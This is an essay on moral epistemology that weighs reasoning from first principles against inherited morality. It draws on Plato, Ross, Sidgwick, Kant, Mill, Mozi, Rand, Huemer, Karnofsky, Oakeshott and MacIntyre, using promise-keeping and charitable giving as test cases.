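# Whether moral beliefs should be derived from first principles or inherited from parents and society

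## What it means to derive or to inherit a moral belief

People derive some moral beliefs by reasoning from principles that seem evident to them. They inherit others from parents, peers and society, often before they are old enough to ask for reasons. Which source deserves more trust is an old question in moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with whether people have moral knowledge, what they know and how they know it. Psychology, behaviour genetics and history now supply some of the evidence.

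An early treatment of the question is the Myth of Er, which comes at the end of Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue on justice from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells of a soldier who dies in battle, revives and reports what he saw among the dead. The just spend a thousand years in heaven and the unjust a thousand years under the earth, and then they all choose their next lives in an order fixed by lot. The man who chooses first has come from heaven. In his last life he lived under an orderly constitution and was virtuous "through habit and without philosophy". He takes the greatest tyranny on offer "without adequate examination" and only afterwards notices that it includes eating his own children. He blames chance, the guardian spirits and everything else except himself.

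In *Are We There Yet?*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue, McAleer describes the man as conventionally good but unreflective, someone whose goodness came more from luck and circumstance than from any firm state of his soul. This is the classic complaint against inherited morality, meaning the moral beliefs and habits that a person takes over from family and society without having worked out their grounds. The story only partly supports the complaint. Habit was enough for the man to live well and earn heaven, but it failed him when he had to choose outside the orderly city that had formed him. Plato also offers another explanation. Most of the souls who chose badly had come from heaven and had no training in suffering, while most of those who had come up from under the earth took their time. Odysseus, who chooses last, searches for a quiet private life because the memory of hardship,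 rather than philosophy, has cured him of his love of honour. The man, who chose first, may have chosen badly as much because he lacked experience of suffering as because he had not reasoned about morality.

### Origin, justification and understanding

One could fault the man's virtue because he got it from his city, because he had no good grounds for it, or because he could not have said why justice was worth having. These are separate complaints, but people arguing about upbringing tend to shift from one to another.

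The origin of a belief is who or what brought the person to hold it, while its justification concerns the support it has. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, calls a belief epistemically justified when the available evidence weighs in its favour, and he distinguishes this from the moral justification of an act. Someone can have good evidence that a wrong act is right, or do the right thing without good evidence that it is right.

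Epistemologists disagree about how far a belief's origin matters to its justification because they disagree about what justification is. Foundationalists hold that justified beliefs must rest on some that are certain or self-evident, so an inherited belief must either have that kind of support or be self-evident itself. Coherentists look at how well a belief fits with everything else the person believes, so its source matters little to them. Reliabilists ask whether a person's beliefs respond to the facts. A belief absorbed from perceptive parents could therefore be justified even if its holder can't argue for it, while the same belief absorbed from parents who were merely repeating a slogan might not be. The genealogical challenge, the objection that someone holds a belief only because of how they were brought up, gets much of its force from reliabilism.

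Understanding is a further matter. According to Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, most recent work takes it to mean grasping why a moral claim is true. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, spells this out as a set of abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim, say "I ought to drive Anna to the airport", and let *q* be the reason it is true, "I promised her I would". A person understands why *p* if she judges that *p* and that *q* is the reason, and if in the right circumstances she can:

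1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude that *p*, or that probably *p*, from the information that *q*;
4. draw the matching conclusion *p′* from *q′*, in a case that is similar but not identical;
5. give the right explanation, *q*, when told that *p*;
6. give the right explanation, *q′*, when told that *p′*.

A child who has memorised an explanation might manage everything on this list that concerns the original case, but he fails when the case is similar but unfamiliar, as Plato's tyrant did. Hills adds that nobody can understand why a false claim is true, however fluent the explanation.

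*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, disputes Hills's account and identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong. It objects that a list of skills in explaining and inferring leaves out what people learn by living through something. Odysseus would have a stronger claim to moral understanding on Sliwa's account than on Hills's.

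The origin of a belief, its justification and the believer's understanding of it are distinct, so a person can inherit a belief and examine it later. Suppose a woman grows up hearing that revenge is wrong. At thirty, after a serious injury, she works through the case for revenge and still rejects it. Her belief came from her parents, but she has now tested its grounds and could state them.

### Three routes to a moral belief

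A person derives a moral belief when she infers it from a first principle, which is a moral claim she accepts without inferring it from another moral claim. She weighs the reasons herself, whatever others believe.

Children absorb moral convictions from their parents, who praise, scold, explain a little and set an example. These convictions feel like plain facts to the child. Hardly anyone objects to children acquiring moral beliefs this way. Sliwa observes that children need moral education and so should take their parents' word on right and wrong, while the same reliance looks improper in adults.

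Moral deference is the adult counterpart. Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, uses the philosopher Sarah McGrath's definition, on which a person defers when she "holds a view solely because another person holds that view". Nguyen quotes a comparison from Robert Paul Wolff, a defender of strict moral autonomy. A mathematician learns from colleagues by hearing arguments and seeing for himself that they are valid, whereas an explorer's audience must accept his account of places they cannot see. Because the definition says "solely", only the explorer's audience defers. An adult who changes her mind because a friend showed her a good argument has reasoned with the friend's help rather than deferred.

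### One belief by each route

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) states that "few moral judgments are more intuitively obvious and more widely shared" than that people should keep their promises. This belief is a convenient example because one person can derive it from first principles and another can inherit it from parents and society.

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) counted promise-keeping among the first principles of morality. He held that a promise creates a prima facie duty, a real claim on the person who made it that settles what to do unless some other morally significant feature of the situation outweighs it. A promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose is outweighed if breaking it would prevent a serious accident. Ross thought the principle self-evident, but only to people with "sufficient mental maturity" who have given it enough attention.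 They reach it through particular cases, much as children reach arithmetic. A child sees that two matches and two more make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually that two and two always make four. Similarly, a person sees that she ought to keep one particular promise, then another, and eventually that promising itself creates the duty.

Ross's reasoner can say why she should drive Anna to the airport, apply that reason to new cases, and describe what competes with it, but she cannot say why promises are binding. Ross admitted that he could not prove the principle to a reader who doubted it and could only ask the reader to reflect again.

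Other philosophers have tried to derive the duty to keep promises from a more general principle. T. M. Scanlon derives it from a duty not to manipulate people unfairly. When people make a promise, they deliberately lead someone to expect an act, knowing that she wants the assurance, so they may not let her down without special justification. John Rawls derives the duty from fairness. Promising is a practice with rules, and anyone who freely takes the benefits of a just practice has to do their part in it, so someone who breaks a promise is a free rider. A person persuaded by either argument can answer the question at which Ross stopped, but the two answers conflict. On Rawls's account, breaking a promise wrongs the practice and everyone who relies on it, while Scanlon objects that it wrongs above all the person who received the promise. Scanlon's account, however, has difficulty with promises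 to people who form no expectation, such as a friend who has heard too many broken promises to believe another. Philosophers are much more certain that promises bind than they are of any explanation why, which is a reason to doubt that a moral belief is only as good as its derivation.

Derivation can also lead someone to reject the belief. William Godwin, in the chapter *Of Promises* of his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), began from the principle that justice is the whole of duty and is measured by usefulness. He reasoned that every possible act tends to help or to harm whether or not anyone has promised it, so we should do useful acts anyway, and a promise cannot justify a harmful one. Godwin concluded that promises are "absolutely considered, an evil", though he allowed that some are unavoidable. Ross gives an example in which keeping a promise to one person would produce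 1,000 units of good and breaking it to help someone else would produce 1,001, with everything else equal. By Godwin's measure one should break the promise, but Ross thought it plain that so small a gain could not justify doing so. Both reasoned from principles they found evident, yet their conclusions conflict, so at least one of them was mistaken.

A girl might instead absorb the belief from her parents, who make her return a borrowed bicycle on the day she said she would and keep their own word to her. David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on promises, thought that people first keep their word because they see that everyone gains from the arrangement. He thought a moral sentiment then grows up around the habit, with help from "public interest, education, and the artifices of politicians". By fifteen, the girl may be able to tell a promise from a prediction,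 know that illness, unlike boredom, excuses breaking a promise, and feel bad when she lets someone down. Sayre-McCord compares this sort of moral competence to speaking a language, which people do grammatically without being able to state the grammar. The girl can explain that she should drive Anna to the airport because she promised, but if asked why that matters, she will probably say that it just does.

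Ross stopped there too, so someone who heard only their final answers could not tell the two apart. The difference is that Ross reached his after considering the rival explanations and testing the principle against hard cases. The girl has not yet done either, though she still could.

Deference is a different case, in which a person accepts a moral belief because someone they trust holds it. For example, a man who promised his late father never to sell the family house might doubt whether the promise still binds him. He asks a friend whose judgement he respects. She says it does, without giving reasons, and he believes her. He can explain why he trusts his source, which the girl probably can't, but he can explain almost nothing about the promise itself. If next month he wonders about a promise to someone who has forgotten it, he will have to ask her again. On Hills's account, he may well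 know that the promise binds him, but he does not understand why.

### The descriptive claim and the normative claim

"Most morality is inherited" is a claim about causes, which researchers can test by comparing parents with children, or twins with each other. "People should rely on the morality they inherit" is a claim about what to do, and so is its denial. Hume's warning about the step from "is" to "ought", which Sayre-McCord sets out, applies here because facts about how people acquire moral beliefs cannot establish how they ought to acquire them without a moral premise connecting the two. A traditionalist might supply the premise that customs which have lasted deserve respect, while a rationalist might supply the premise that nobody should act on a belief without examining it. Both premises need a defense, which a high rate of moral transmission from parents to children does not provide.

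The facts about how people form moral beliefs still limit what advice makes sense. If nobody could form a moral belief independently of their upbringing, there would be little point in urging people to try.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code that a society or group puts forward or an individual accepts. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The claim that children inherit the morality of their society is close to a truism in the descriptive sense, but it would be very surprising in the normative sense, because it would mean that parents had been passing on what all rational people would endorse.

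### Whether a society can be wrong

All this rests on an assumption from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Cultural relativists hold that an act is right if, and only if, it accords with the norms of one's society. Sayre-McCord points out that finding out what is right then becomes ordinary sociology. On this view inheritance looks very safe, because a child who absorbs the local code accurately has true moral beliefs. It also follows that a reformer who condemns slavery in a society that accepts it is in error until enough people agree with her. If moral truths do not depend on what a society accepts, then the slaveholding society is wrong, and it may raise generations who share the mistake with complete confidence.

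Relativism offers less safety than it appears to. Most people belong to several groups at once, perhaps a family, a church and a country, whose codes conflict, and relativists need a way to decide which code counts. They also need support from outside the code, because a survey of local norms can't answer Sayre-McCord's question of how anyone knows that rightness is just conformity to those norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* sets out two sceptical explanations of deep moral disagreement between societies. Moral facts may be relative to the group, or there may be no moral facts at all, in which case neither reasoning nor upbringing leads to moral knowledge.

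Someone can reject relativism and still defend inherited morality, as McPherson (2017), who believes in objective moral truth, does in *Traditional Morality and Sacred Values*. For him, "traditional morality" can mean either the morality common to humanity through most of its history or the wisdom handed down by one particular tradition. He argues that people reach the common morality only through a particular tradition, and that traditions "in good order" should converge, though some details will still differ. Socrates, as McAleer presents him, also thinks that a society can be wrong, but he disagrees with McPherson about how to detect the error. He gives long-standing custom little or no weight and wants every inherited value to be examined rationally.

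## The case for reasoning from first principles

Like Socrates, who lived at about the same time, the Chinese philosopher Mozi gave custom little weight. He attacked the elaborate funerals that respectable people thought they owed their parents. The Chinese Text Project's *Simplicity in Funerals III* gives his case in English. A lord was buried with gold, jade, carts and horses, and sometimes with dozens or hundreds of people who had to die with him. An ordinary death could use up a family's wealth. Mourners lived in a hut, slept on straw and starved themselves until they looked ill, and for a parent this lasted three years.

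Mozi asked whether elaborate funerals and long mourning made the poor richer, the population larger or the state more orderly, and concluded that they did the opposite. His opponents asked why, then, the gentlemen of the Middle Kingdom all kept up these practices. Mozi answered that "habit affords convenience and custom carries approval". He described a tribe that ate its first-born sons for the good of their younger brothers, another that scraped the flesh off dead parents and threw it away, and another that burned them. Each approved of its own practice, just as the gentlemen approved of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, an article on the movement Mozi founded, draws the inference that if other people's customs can be wrong, so can one's own, and the fact that a practice is customary does not show that it is right.

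The Mohists argued that few parents are benevolent, so if everyone copied their parents, most people would be copying someone who was not benevolent. They rejected teachers and rulers as models for the same reason. They chose Heaven as their model instead, which they believed benefited everyone impartially.

Mozi's argument has some merit, but he did not derive morality from principles alone. Mohist standards were models for comparison, like a carpenter's set square, rather than premises for deduction. Mozi also took care to show that the ancient sage-kings had plain burials, which suggests that he gave tradition some weight. And his story about the first-born sons works only on readers who are already sure that eating children is wrong, a belief they presumably held long before they read any philosophy.

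### Thinking for oneself

In his 1784 essay "What is Enlightenment?", Immanuel Kant objected to letting other people do one's thinking. He defined enlightenment as emergence from "self-incurred immaturity", the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. It is self-incurred when people have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. Kant wrote that a man needs to make no effort if he has a book to understand things for him, a spiritual adviser to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet. His guardians also warn him that it would be dangerous to walk alone. Kant thought the danger was small and that people would learn to walk after a few falls.

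Kant held that, whatever their own conclusions, an officer on duty must obey orders, a citizen must pay his taxes, and a clergyman must teach his congregation the doctrine of his church. But all of them must be free to criticise the orders, the taxes or the doctrine in print. He called any agreement by one generation to fix its doctrines for ever "a crime against human nature", because it would stop the next generation from correcting them. So a person can think independently, in Kant's sense, while still living largely by inherited rules.

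In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) called customs "presumptive evidence" of what experience had taught other people, and he thought it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before one was born. But he gave three reasons against following custom merely because it is custom. First, the experience behind it may have been too narrow, or people may have misread it. Second, a sound custom may not suit a particular person, since "Customs are made for customary circumstances, and customary characters". Third, following even a sound and suitable custom merely because it is custom does not develop a person's judgement, because mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. The third reason is the broadest, since it would apply even to someone who had inherited only true beliefs.

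Mill's argument for experiments in living does not carry over easily to duties, because he was writing mainly about how people should run their own lives and made an exception where the rights of others are at stake. His history is also poor. He blamed the "despotism of custom" for holding back human advancement everywhere, and he claimed that in the East only a tyrant drunk with power resists an argument from custom. Mozi, a man of low social status, had resisted such an argument more than two thousand years earlier.

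### From self-evident principles to a duty of benevolence

Neither Kant's essay nor Mill's chapter explains how to get from a principle to a duty. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, worked this out in unusual detail. He began by asking which principles deserve to be starting points, and he set four tests:

1. The terms of the principle must be clear and precise.
2. The principle must still seem self-evident after careful reflection.
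3. It must be consistent with the other principles that seem self-evident.
4. Other people, if their judgement seems as good as one's own, must not deny it.

Sidgwick meant the second test to catch the effects of upbringing, since people who hear something often enough may come to think it self-evident. He compared this with etiquette. Most people see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as they see what is right, and they want to comply without needing a reason. On reflection, though, they recognise that polite society is the final authority on etiquette. Some of what passes for morality may be convention of the same sort, and Sidgwick thought this easier to notice in other people's morality than in one's own. He therefore wanted people to test any rule they obey from habit.

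The reasoning behind the fourth test is that when two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Someone with no more reason to suspect the other person of error than herself should become neutral for now.

Sidgwick concluded that common-sense morality, the rules and judgements that most members of a society accept before any theorising, mostly fails. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but it is less clear whether a promise still binds when circumstances have changed radically and the person who received it has died. Hurka (2014) cites this example from Sidgwick in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, and it resembles the case of the man who promised his late father never to sell the house. A rule precise enough to settle the matter needs qualifications, and once people add them, the rule no longer seems self-evident and people no longer agree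 on it.

Sidgwick also warned against "sham-axioms", which seem certain only because they are tautologies. "One ought to aim at one's own good" is an example if "good" means what one ought to aim at.

The principles that Sidgwick thought did pass are very abstract. One is that it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are different people. Another is that a difference in time is not, by itself, a reason to care more about one moment of one's life than another. He found these as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. He then derived a duty of benevolence as follows:

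1. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods of the different moments of her life. In the same way, universal good consists of the goods of all the individuals who can feel.
2. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", no individual's good matters more than anyone else's, unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other.
3. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, so far as she can bring it about, and not merely at one part of it.
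4. Therefore each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as her own, except where it is smaller, less certain or harder to achieve.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. An egoist can accept that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's happiness matters more than anyone else's, and still ask why she should adopt that point of view. Sidgwick admitted that he had no argument to convert an egoist who claimed only that her own happiness was her ultimate end.

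Hurka objects that the axioms are ambiguous. If step 4 means that everyone's good counts equally when other things are equal, most people will agree, but a promise or other duty might still outweigh the greater good. If it means that nothing else ever counts, it yields consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results, but then it is neither intuitive nor widely accepted, so it fails Sidgwick's own tests. Hurka also thinks Sidgwick was wrong to treat conflicts between common-sense duties as contradictions, since Ross's prima facie duties can conflict without contradicting each other. These objections seem right. They leave Sidgwick with a strong general reason to help other people, but not a duty that overrides everything else.

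### The false promise

Kant derived duties differently in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He thought morality could not depend on what anyone happens to want, so its basic principle had to concern the form of people's policies, which he called maxims. He concluded that one should act only on a maxim that one could also will to be a universal law.

Kant considers a man who needs money and knows he will never be able to repay it. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises repayment. His maxim is to borrow when he is short of money by making a promise he knows he will not keep. If everyone in need did the same, as if by a law of nature, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not borrow by making one. He therefore cannot consistently will both his maxim and a world in which everybody acts on it. Kant objects that the man relies on other people to keep a rule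 from which he exempts himself, and this objection holds even if his particular lie does no damage to public trust.

The test's result depends heavily on how one describes the maxim. If the man's policy is to lie for a loan only on a Tuesday and only if he has a scar on his left thumb, everyone could adopt it and promising would survive. A woman who shops at seven in the morning because the shops are empty does nothing wrong, yet her plan would fail if everyone followed it. Kantians reply that the test applies to the policy a person is really acting on. This reply handles the man's case better than the woman's.

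### Life as the standard of value

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand distrusted appeals to self-evidence and tried to start from facts about living things. In her essay *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), she defined a value as something one acts to gain or keep. Values therefore require someone who can act and to whom the outcome matters. Rand argued that only living things fit this description, because only they face the alternative of existing or not existing. A robot that nothing could damage or destroy would have no values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

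Ayn Rand argued that an organism's own life is the standard of what is good for it. In her view, plants and animals pursue their survival automatically, but human beings survive by reasoning, which they have to choose to do. She concluded that the standard for human beings is the life proper to a rational creature, and that each person's highest purpose is their own life. She made rationality the chief virtue and held that people should sacrifice neither themselves to others nor others to themselves.

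Ayn Rand's claim that life is the standard of value counts as a first principle because she did not infer it from another moral claim. She inferred it from facts, so she needed an answer to Hume's warning about deriving "ought" from "is". In *On the Randian Argument* (1971), the philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that she had one. Even if only living things can have values, it does not follow that life is what they ought to value most. Only a living person can enjoy music, but people do not listen to music in order to stay alive. Rand's premises therefore do not establish whether a soldier who dies to save his friends is making a mistake.

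### What a comfortable person owes to distant strangers

Suppose a dentist earns £100,000 a year, much more than she needs. She has good reason to believe that a charity saves malnourished children in a country she will never visit. How much should she give?

On Sidgwick's principle, she should give £50 if it would do more good there than it would do her, and then ask the same about the next £50. She may stop only when another gift would hurt her as much as it helped anyone else. Sidgwick softened this by saying that in practice each person should chiefly look after a limited number of people, mostly those closest to them. But this is a claim about how to do the most good, and it weakens as helping people far away gets easier.

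*Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer, 2008) discusses Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think it seriously wrong to let the child drown in order to keep one's clothes dry and get to a lecture on time, but few think it seriously wrong to buy luxuries while children starve abroad. Singer suggests that people judge the cases differently because of physical distance, while Peter Unger attributes it to how conspicuous the suffering is. Neither looks like a good reason to help one child and not the other. Someone who had already given away most of her income would still have to wade into the pond, so by the same reasoning she would still have to give more to children abroad.

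Kant would ask whether a person could will a world in which nobody helped anyone. Such a world is possible, unlike one in which false promises work for everybody. But Kant argued that she could not will it, because she is bound to need help herself someday and would then want it. She must therefore make other people's happiness one of her aims, though she has considerable choice about whom to help and how much. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant allowed people to do more for those close to them, and said nobody should give so much that she comes to need charity herself. He added that the rich often owe their wealth to injustice, in which case their giving may be less generous than it looks.

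According to Rand, the dentist owes the children nothing. In *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1963), Rand approved of rescuing a drowning stranger if the risk is small, but she regarded illness and poverty as ordinary risks of life rather than emergencies. The dentist may give if she cares about the children and can easily afford it, but she acts wrongly if she gives up something that matters more to her for something that matters less.

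These answers might come to £60,000 a year, a few thousand pounds and nothing, even though the dentist's income and the children's needs are the same in each case. Sidgwick, Kant and Rand would all condemn the man who borrows on a false promise, but their principles lead them to different answers on a question that could determine what the dentist does with most of her money.

### Whether the principles are inherited too

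Mozi's argument also applies to people who reason from principles, since they were also raised in a particular society. *Skeptics of Religion Should Question Their Moral Theology*, a New Ideal essay sympathetic to Rand, suggests that Kant, Sidgwick and many later secular thinkers, who made impartiality central to morality, took the idea from religion. Kant grew up in an especially devout Lutheran sect. Aristotle and the other major Greek philosophers treated a person's own flourishing as the aim of ethics, so impartiality can hardly be obvious to everyone who thinks carefully.

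The Mohists in China arrived at impartial concern centuries before Christianity existed, so it cannot simply be a Christian habit. But they modelled it on Heaven, so theirs was not a secular discovery either.

The worry applies to every moral intuition, meaning any case where a moral claim seems true to someone without conscious inference. Huemer quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who points out that people can assess their value judgements only by using other value judgements. If illegitimate influences have distorted all of these judgements, reflecting on them is like "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

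Huemer gives two replies. In the first, a detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence plate and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be confident of the matching plate because the odds of such a match by chance are about one in 145 million. In the same way, a minority of accurate intuitions might fit together and stand out from the rest. But the argument works only if the witnesses have not talked to each other. People who grew up in one society have been talking to each other all their lives, and their intuitions may agree for that reason.

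Huemer's second reply is stronger. Biases push in predictable directions, so people can look for intuitions that a given bias would not produce. He would discount intuitions that are peculiar to one's own culture or flatter it, that favour oneself, or that encourage behaviour likely to spread one's genes. This makes him more willing to revise common-sense morality than philosophers who keep whichever intuitions feel strongest.

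He also thinks that generality matters. Emotion and culture can bias both judgements about particular cases and rules such as "adultery is wrong", and people may also accept such rules without thinking of unusual cases. Very abstract principles arouse less emotion, and a society with detailed rules about marriage probably has no settled view on, say, what gives a being rights. But abstract principles can still be false in cases that nobody has thought of. For example, the principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause sounds obvious, but it fails if two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet kills him a moment before the second would have.

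Huemer puts most trust in formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without calling anything good or bad. One of them is that if a first outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. He uses the second against the common-sense rule that one may not harm a person in certain ways merely to give someone else a slightly greater benefit. Suppose that two actions would affect two people like this:

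| Action | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| A and B together | +1 | +1 |

The common-sense rule seems to forbid A and to forbid B. Yet doing both leaves each person better off, and it is hard to see what could be wrong with that. Either the rule or the formal principle needs revising. Huemer suggests it may be the rule but leaves the question open. The formal principle also faces a possible counterexample, since two drugs might each poison a patient if she took them separately but cure her if she took them together. Huemer also states a stricter version that avoids this counterexample by requiring that B still be wrong given that one does A.

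Huemer admits that formal principles cannot produce a whole morality. Sidgwick's claim that a rational being should aim at good generally is not formal, because it specifies what to aim at. Although many people reject it, it still does fairly well by Huemer's standards because it doesn't favour oneself, one's family or one's country. Rand's conclusion favours whoever accepts it. Huemer would be suspicious of this if she had offered the conclusion as an intuition, but she argued for it, so critics have to find the fault in her argument.

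### Why careful reasoners disagree

The dentist may reasonably wonder how useful first principles are if they lead to three different answers. By Sidgwick's fourth test, she should be less confident in all three answers if equally good judges disagree about them.

The best reply is that derivation shows where the disagreement lies. Sidgwick and Rand disagree about whether being rational commits a person to the good of others, while Hurka and Ross disagree with Sidgwick about whether other duties can compete with the general good. The dentist can examine each of these steps separately, and some are weaker than others. If Hurka is right, Sidgwick's principle does not establish that she must give until giving more would hurt her as much as it helps others, and if Nozick is right, Rand has not shown that she may ignore the children. These objections weaken both extreme answers, so the view that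 she has a real but limited duty to help looks better by comparison.

A traditionalist could point out that most people already believed something like this. But most people also tended to believe that distance makes a large moral difference, and Singer's pond example gives the dentist a reason to doubt that.

Inherited moralities conflict too. The peoples in Mozi's story were as confident in their customs as any philosopher is in an axiom, and none of them could have settled the dispute by consulting their parents. Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics was still at an early stage, so it was too soon to tell whether the people studying it would ever agree. He later argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantian and consequentialist ethics support the same principles, but he had to revise both theories to reach that result, and his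 argument doesn't reconcile them with Rand's.

### Ethics that would survive later scrutiny

In *Future-proof ethics*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a practical reason to risk reasoning from principles. He thinks common sense has a terrible record. Respectable people once accepted slavery, wife-beating and the execution of homosexuals, and their intuitions felt as natural to them as ours do to us. He wants a way of making decisions that will still look good after much more moral progress, whether to later generations or to himself after more thought.

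Karnofsky proposes choosing a few principles and deriving everything else from them, because moral intuitions are sometimes sound and sometimes distorted by convenience, fashion, disgust at unfamiliar people or the complexity of a situation. Nobody can properly examine thousands of separate intuitions, but a person can examine two or three at length and pick those that seem least dependent on the conventions of the time. He compares this with science. People can guess fairly well how a vase will fall from a desk, but the law of gravitation also works in situations nobody has met before. He also compares it with law, where written rules leave less room for a judge's moods and prejudices.

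One of Karnofsky's principles is a thin form of utilitarianism. He holds that ethics should serve the needs and wants of others, and he draws on the economist John Harsanyi to argue that this requires weighing different benefits consistently. Saving one child from drowning, for example, must be worth as much as educating some specific number of children. It also means that sparing enough people a speck of dust in the eye would be worth more than saving a life. His other principle is sentientism, the view that anything that can feel pleasure and suffering counts morally, including farm animals. Together, the two principles imply that reducing suffering on factory farms could matter more than many causes that feel more urgent. Karnofsky finds such conclusions uncomfortable, but he suspects that much of his discomfort is only a reluctance to seem weird.

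The comparison with science is weaker than he needs. Physicists trust the law of gravitation because they have checked its predictions against what happens, but we have no comparable way to check a surprising moral conclusion. Relying on a few principles also concentrates the risk of error, because a mistake in one affects everything that follows from it, while a bad rule in common-sense morality may do damage in only one area.

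Karnofsky compromises between the system and more conventional ethics. He keeps some personal rules that he does not derive from the system, including that deceiving people is bad and that keeping his word is good. He applies utilitarian reasoning to questions where it does not challenge those rules, such as where to donate. Godwin set no such limit on his principle, and he ended up calling promises an evil.

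## The case for inherited morality

Karnofsky keeps his word without deriving the rule from his system. In *The Tower of Babel* (1948), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott held that most good conduct is like this, and that Europeans had come to trust principles too much. Oakeshott and the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre and Bernard Williams defended inherited morality by arguing that people can understand moral ideas only by living among others who use them. The statesman Edmund Burke and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued instead that customs which have lasted contain information that no individual could work out alone. These arguments are independent, because people can learn all they understand about right and wrong from a society whose customs are mostly harmful, and can benefit from sound customs without understanding any of them.

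### Two forms of moral life

Oakeshott called one form of moral life a habit of affection and behaviour. Children acquire it as they acquire a language, by living with people who already behave in a certain way. They begin by imitating and gradually become more selective. Someone with this habit doesn't consult a rule before pulling a stranger back from the kerb, and wouldn't have time to.

In the other form, people consciously apply a criterion, either a rule or an ideal. Kevin Williams (2014) explains in *Oakeshott and the Complex Ecology of the Moral Life* that people must choose their ideals in the abstract and put them into words, then learn to apply them, and finally learn to defend them against critics. Oakeshott thought that this was too much to ask of anyone who is not "something of a philosopher", and that working out how an ideal applies can stop people from acting at all. He also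 thought that it encouraged fanaticism, leading people to pursue justice and forget charity. Laursen (2013), in *Michael Oakeshott, Wendy Brown, and the Paradoxes of Anti-Moralism*, quotes his line that "a passion for righteousness has made many a man hard and merciless". Habits change constantly in small, unplanned ways, as languages do, whereas people who have committed themselves to an ideal tend to defend it and resist change.

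These complaints rest on the claim that principles summarise existing practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott*, he regarded rules as "abridgments" of customs, habits and skills. Elsewhere he compared them to a cookery book, which summarises what somebody already knew about cooking and is of little use to someone who has never been in a kitchen. On this view, Ross's reasoner could already make promises, keep them and recognise a good excuse. The principle that promises should be kept summarised what she could do, and she did not discover the duty by looking at a self-evident principle.

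Oakeshott is probably right about the order in which people learn, but a principle that began as a summary of a practice can still correct that practice. Children learn arithmetic by counting matches, as Ross pointed out, and can later use it to show that someone has miscounted.

Oakeshott wanted habit to produce conduct and reflection to criticise it. He thought living by habit alone was both impossible and undesirable. People who have only habits can't explain what they do, and when a stranger challenges them they may abandon their habits or cling to them superstitiously. He also complained that the West had reversed the roles of habit and reflection, and he saw the sign of this in the man who preaches social justice but has no habit of ordinary decency.

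Kevin Williams finds people of this sort in Guy de Maupassant's story *Boule de Suif*. A prostitute fleeing the German occupation of Rouen shares her food with the respectable passengers in her coach, who have been ignoring her. A German officer then refuses to let the coach leave unless she sleeps with him. At first the passengers share her outrage, but as the days pass they produce one moral argument after another for giving in. When she does, they despise her for it and won't share their food.

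He also gives an example that favours principles. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, a poor and talkative spinster, in front of their friends. Mr Knightley tells her why it was wrong. Miss Bates has lost money and standing and will probably lose more, and the rest of the party will follow Emma's example. Emma's upbringing did not stop her from making the joke, so she needs someone to explain the reasons. But Knightley's reasons work because she grew up with the same standards and recognises them at once.

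The philosopher Peter Winch objected that a morality of habit is mere conformity. Kevin Williams replies that there are different kinds of habit. A soldier salutes the same way every time, whereas someone who habitually gives up her seat on the bus still has to judge whether a particular passenger would welcome the offer or feel insulted. Oakeshott meant the second kind, and he later replaced the word "habit" with "practice". The reply works, but it implies that good habits require judgement, and a person with judgement can usually say something about her reasons.

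### Reasoning as part of a tradition

MacIntyre goes further than Oakeshott by holding that reasoning itself belongs to traditions. In *After Virtue* (1981) he describes an adult who teaches a clever seven-year-old chess by paying him in sweets to play, with extra sweets if he wins. While the boy cares only about sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. If he keeps playing, he may come to value things that only chess and games like it offer, such as a particular kind of analytical skill. He then has a reason not to cheat, because cheating would deprive him of what he now wants. Nobody could have given him that reason before he played, since he lacked the experience to understand it.

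MacIntyre thinks much of morality is like this. People learn what courage or justice is for by taking part in activities that need them, and each activity has a history of people arguing over how to do it well. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argues that standards of good reasoning also develop within traditions, and that nobody can judge from outside all of them. He would not be surprised that Kant, Sidgwick and Rand give the dentist three different answers. In his view, modern moral arguments never end because people have taken their premises from different traditions and discarded the background that once made sense of them.

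The chess example is convincing for chess, but moral reasons may not be as closed to outsiders. A boy who has never played chess can still understand that his opponent will be upset if he steals her queen. The Mohists in China and Christians in Europe also came separately to the idea that one should care about people impartially, which suggests that some moral reasoning doesn't depend on one particular tradition.

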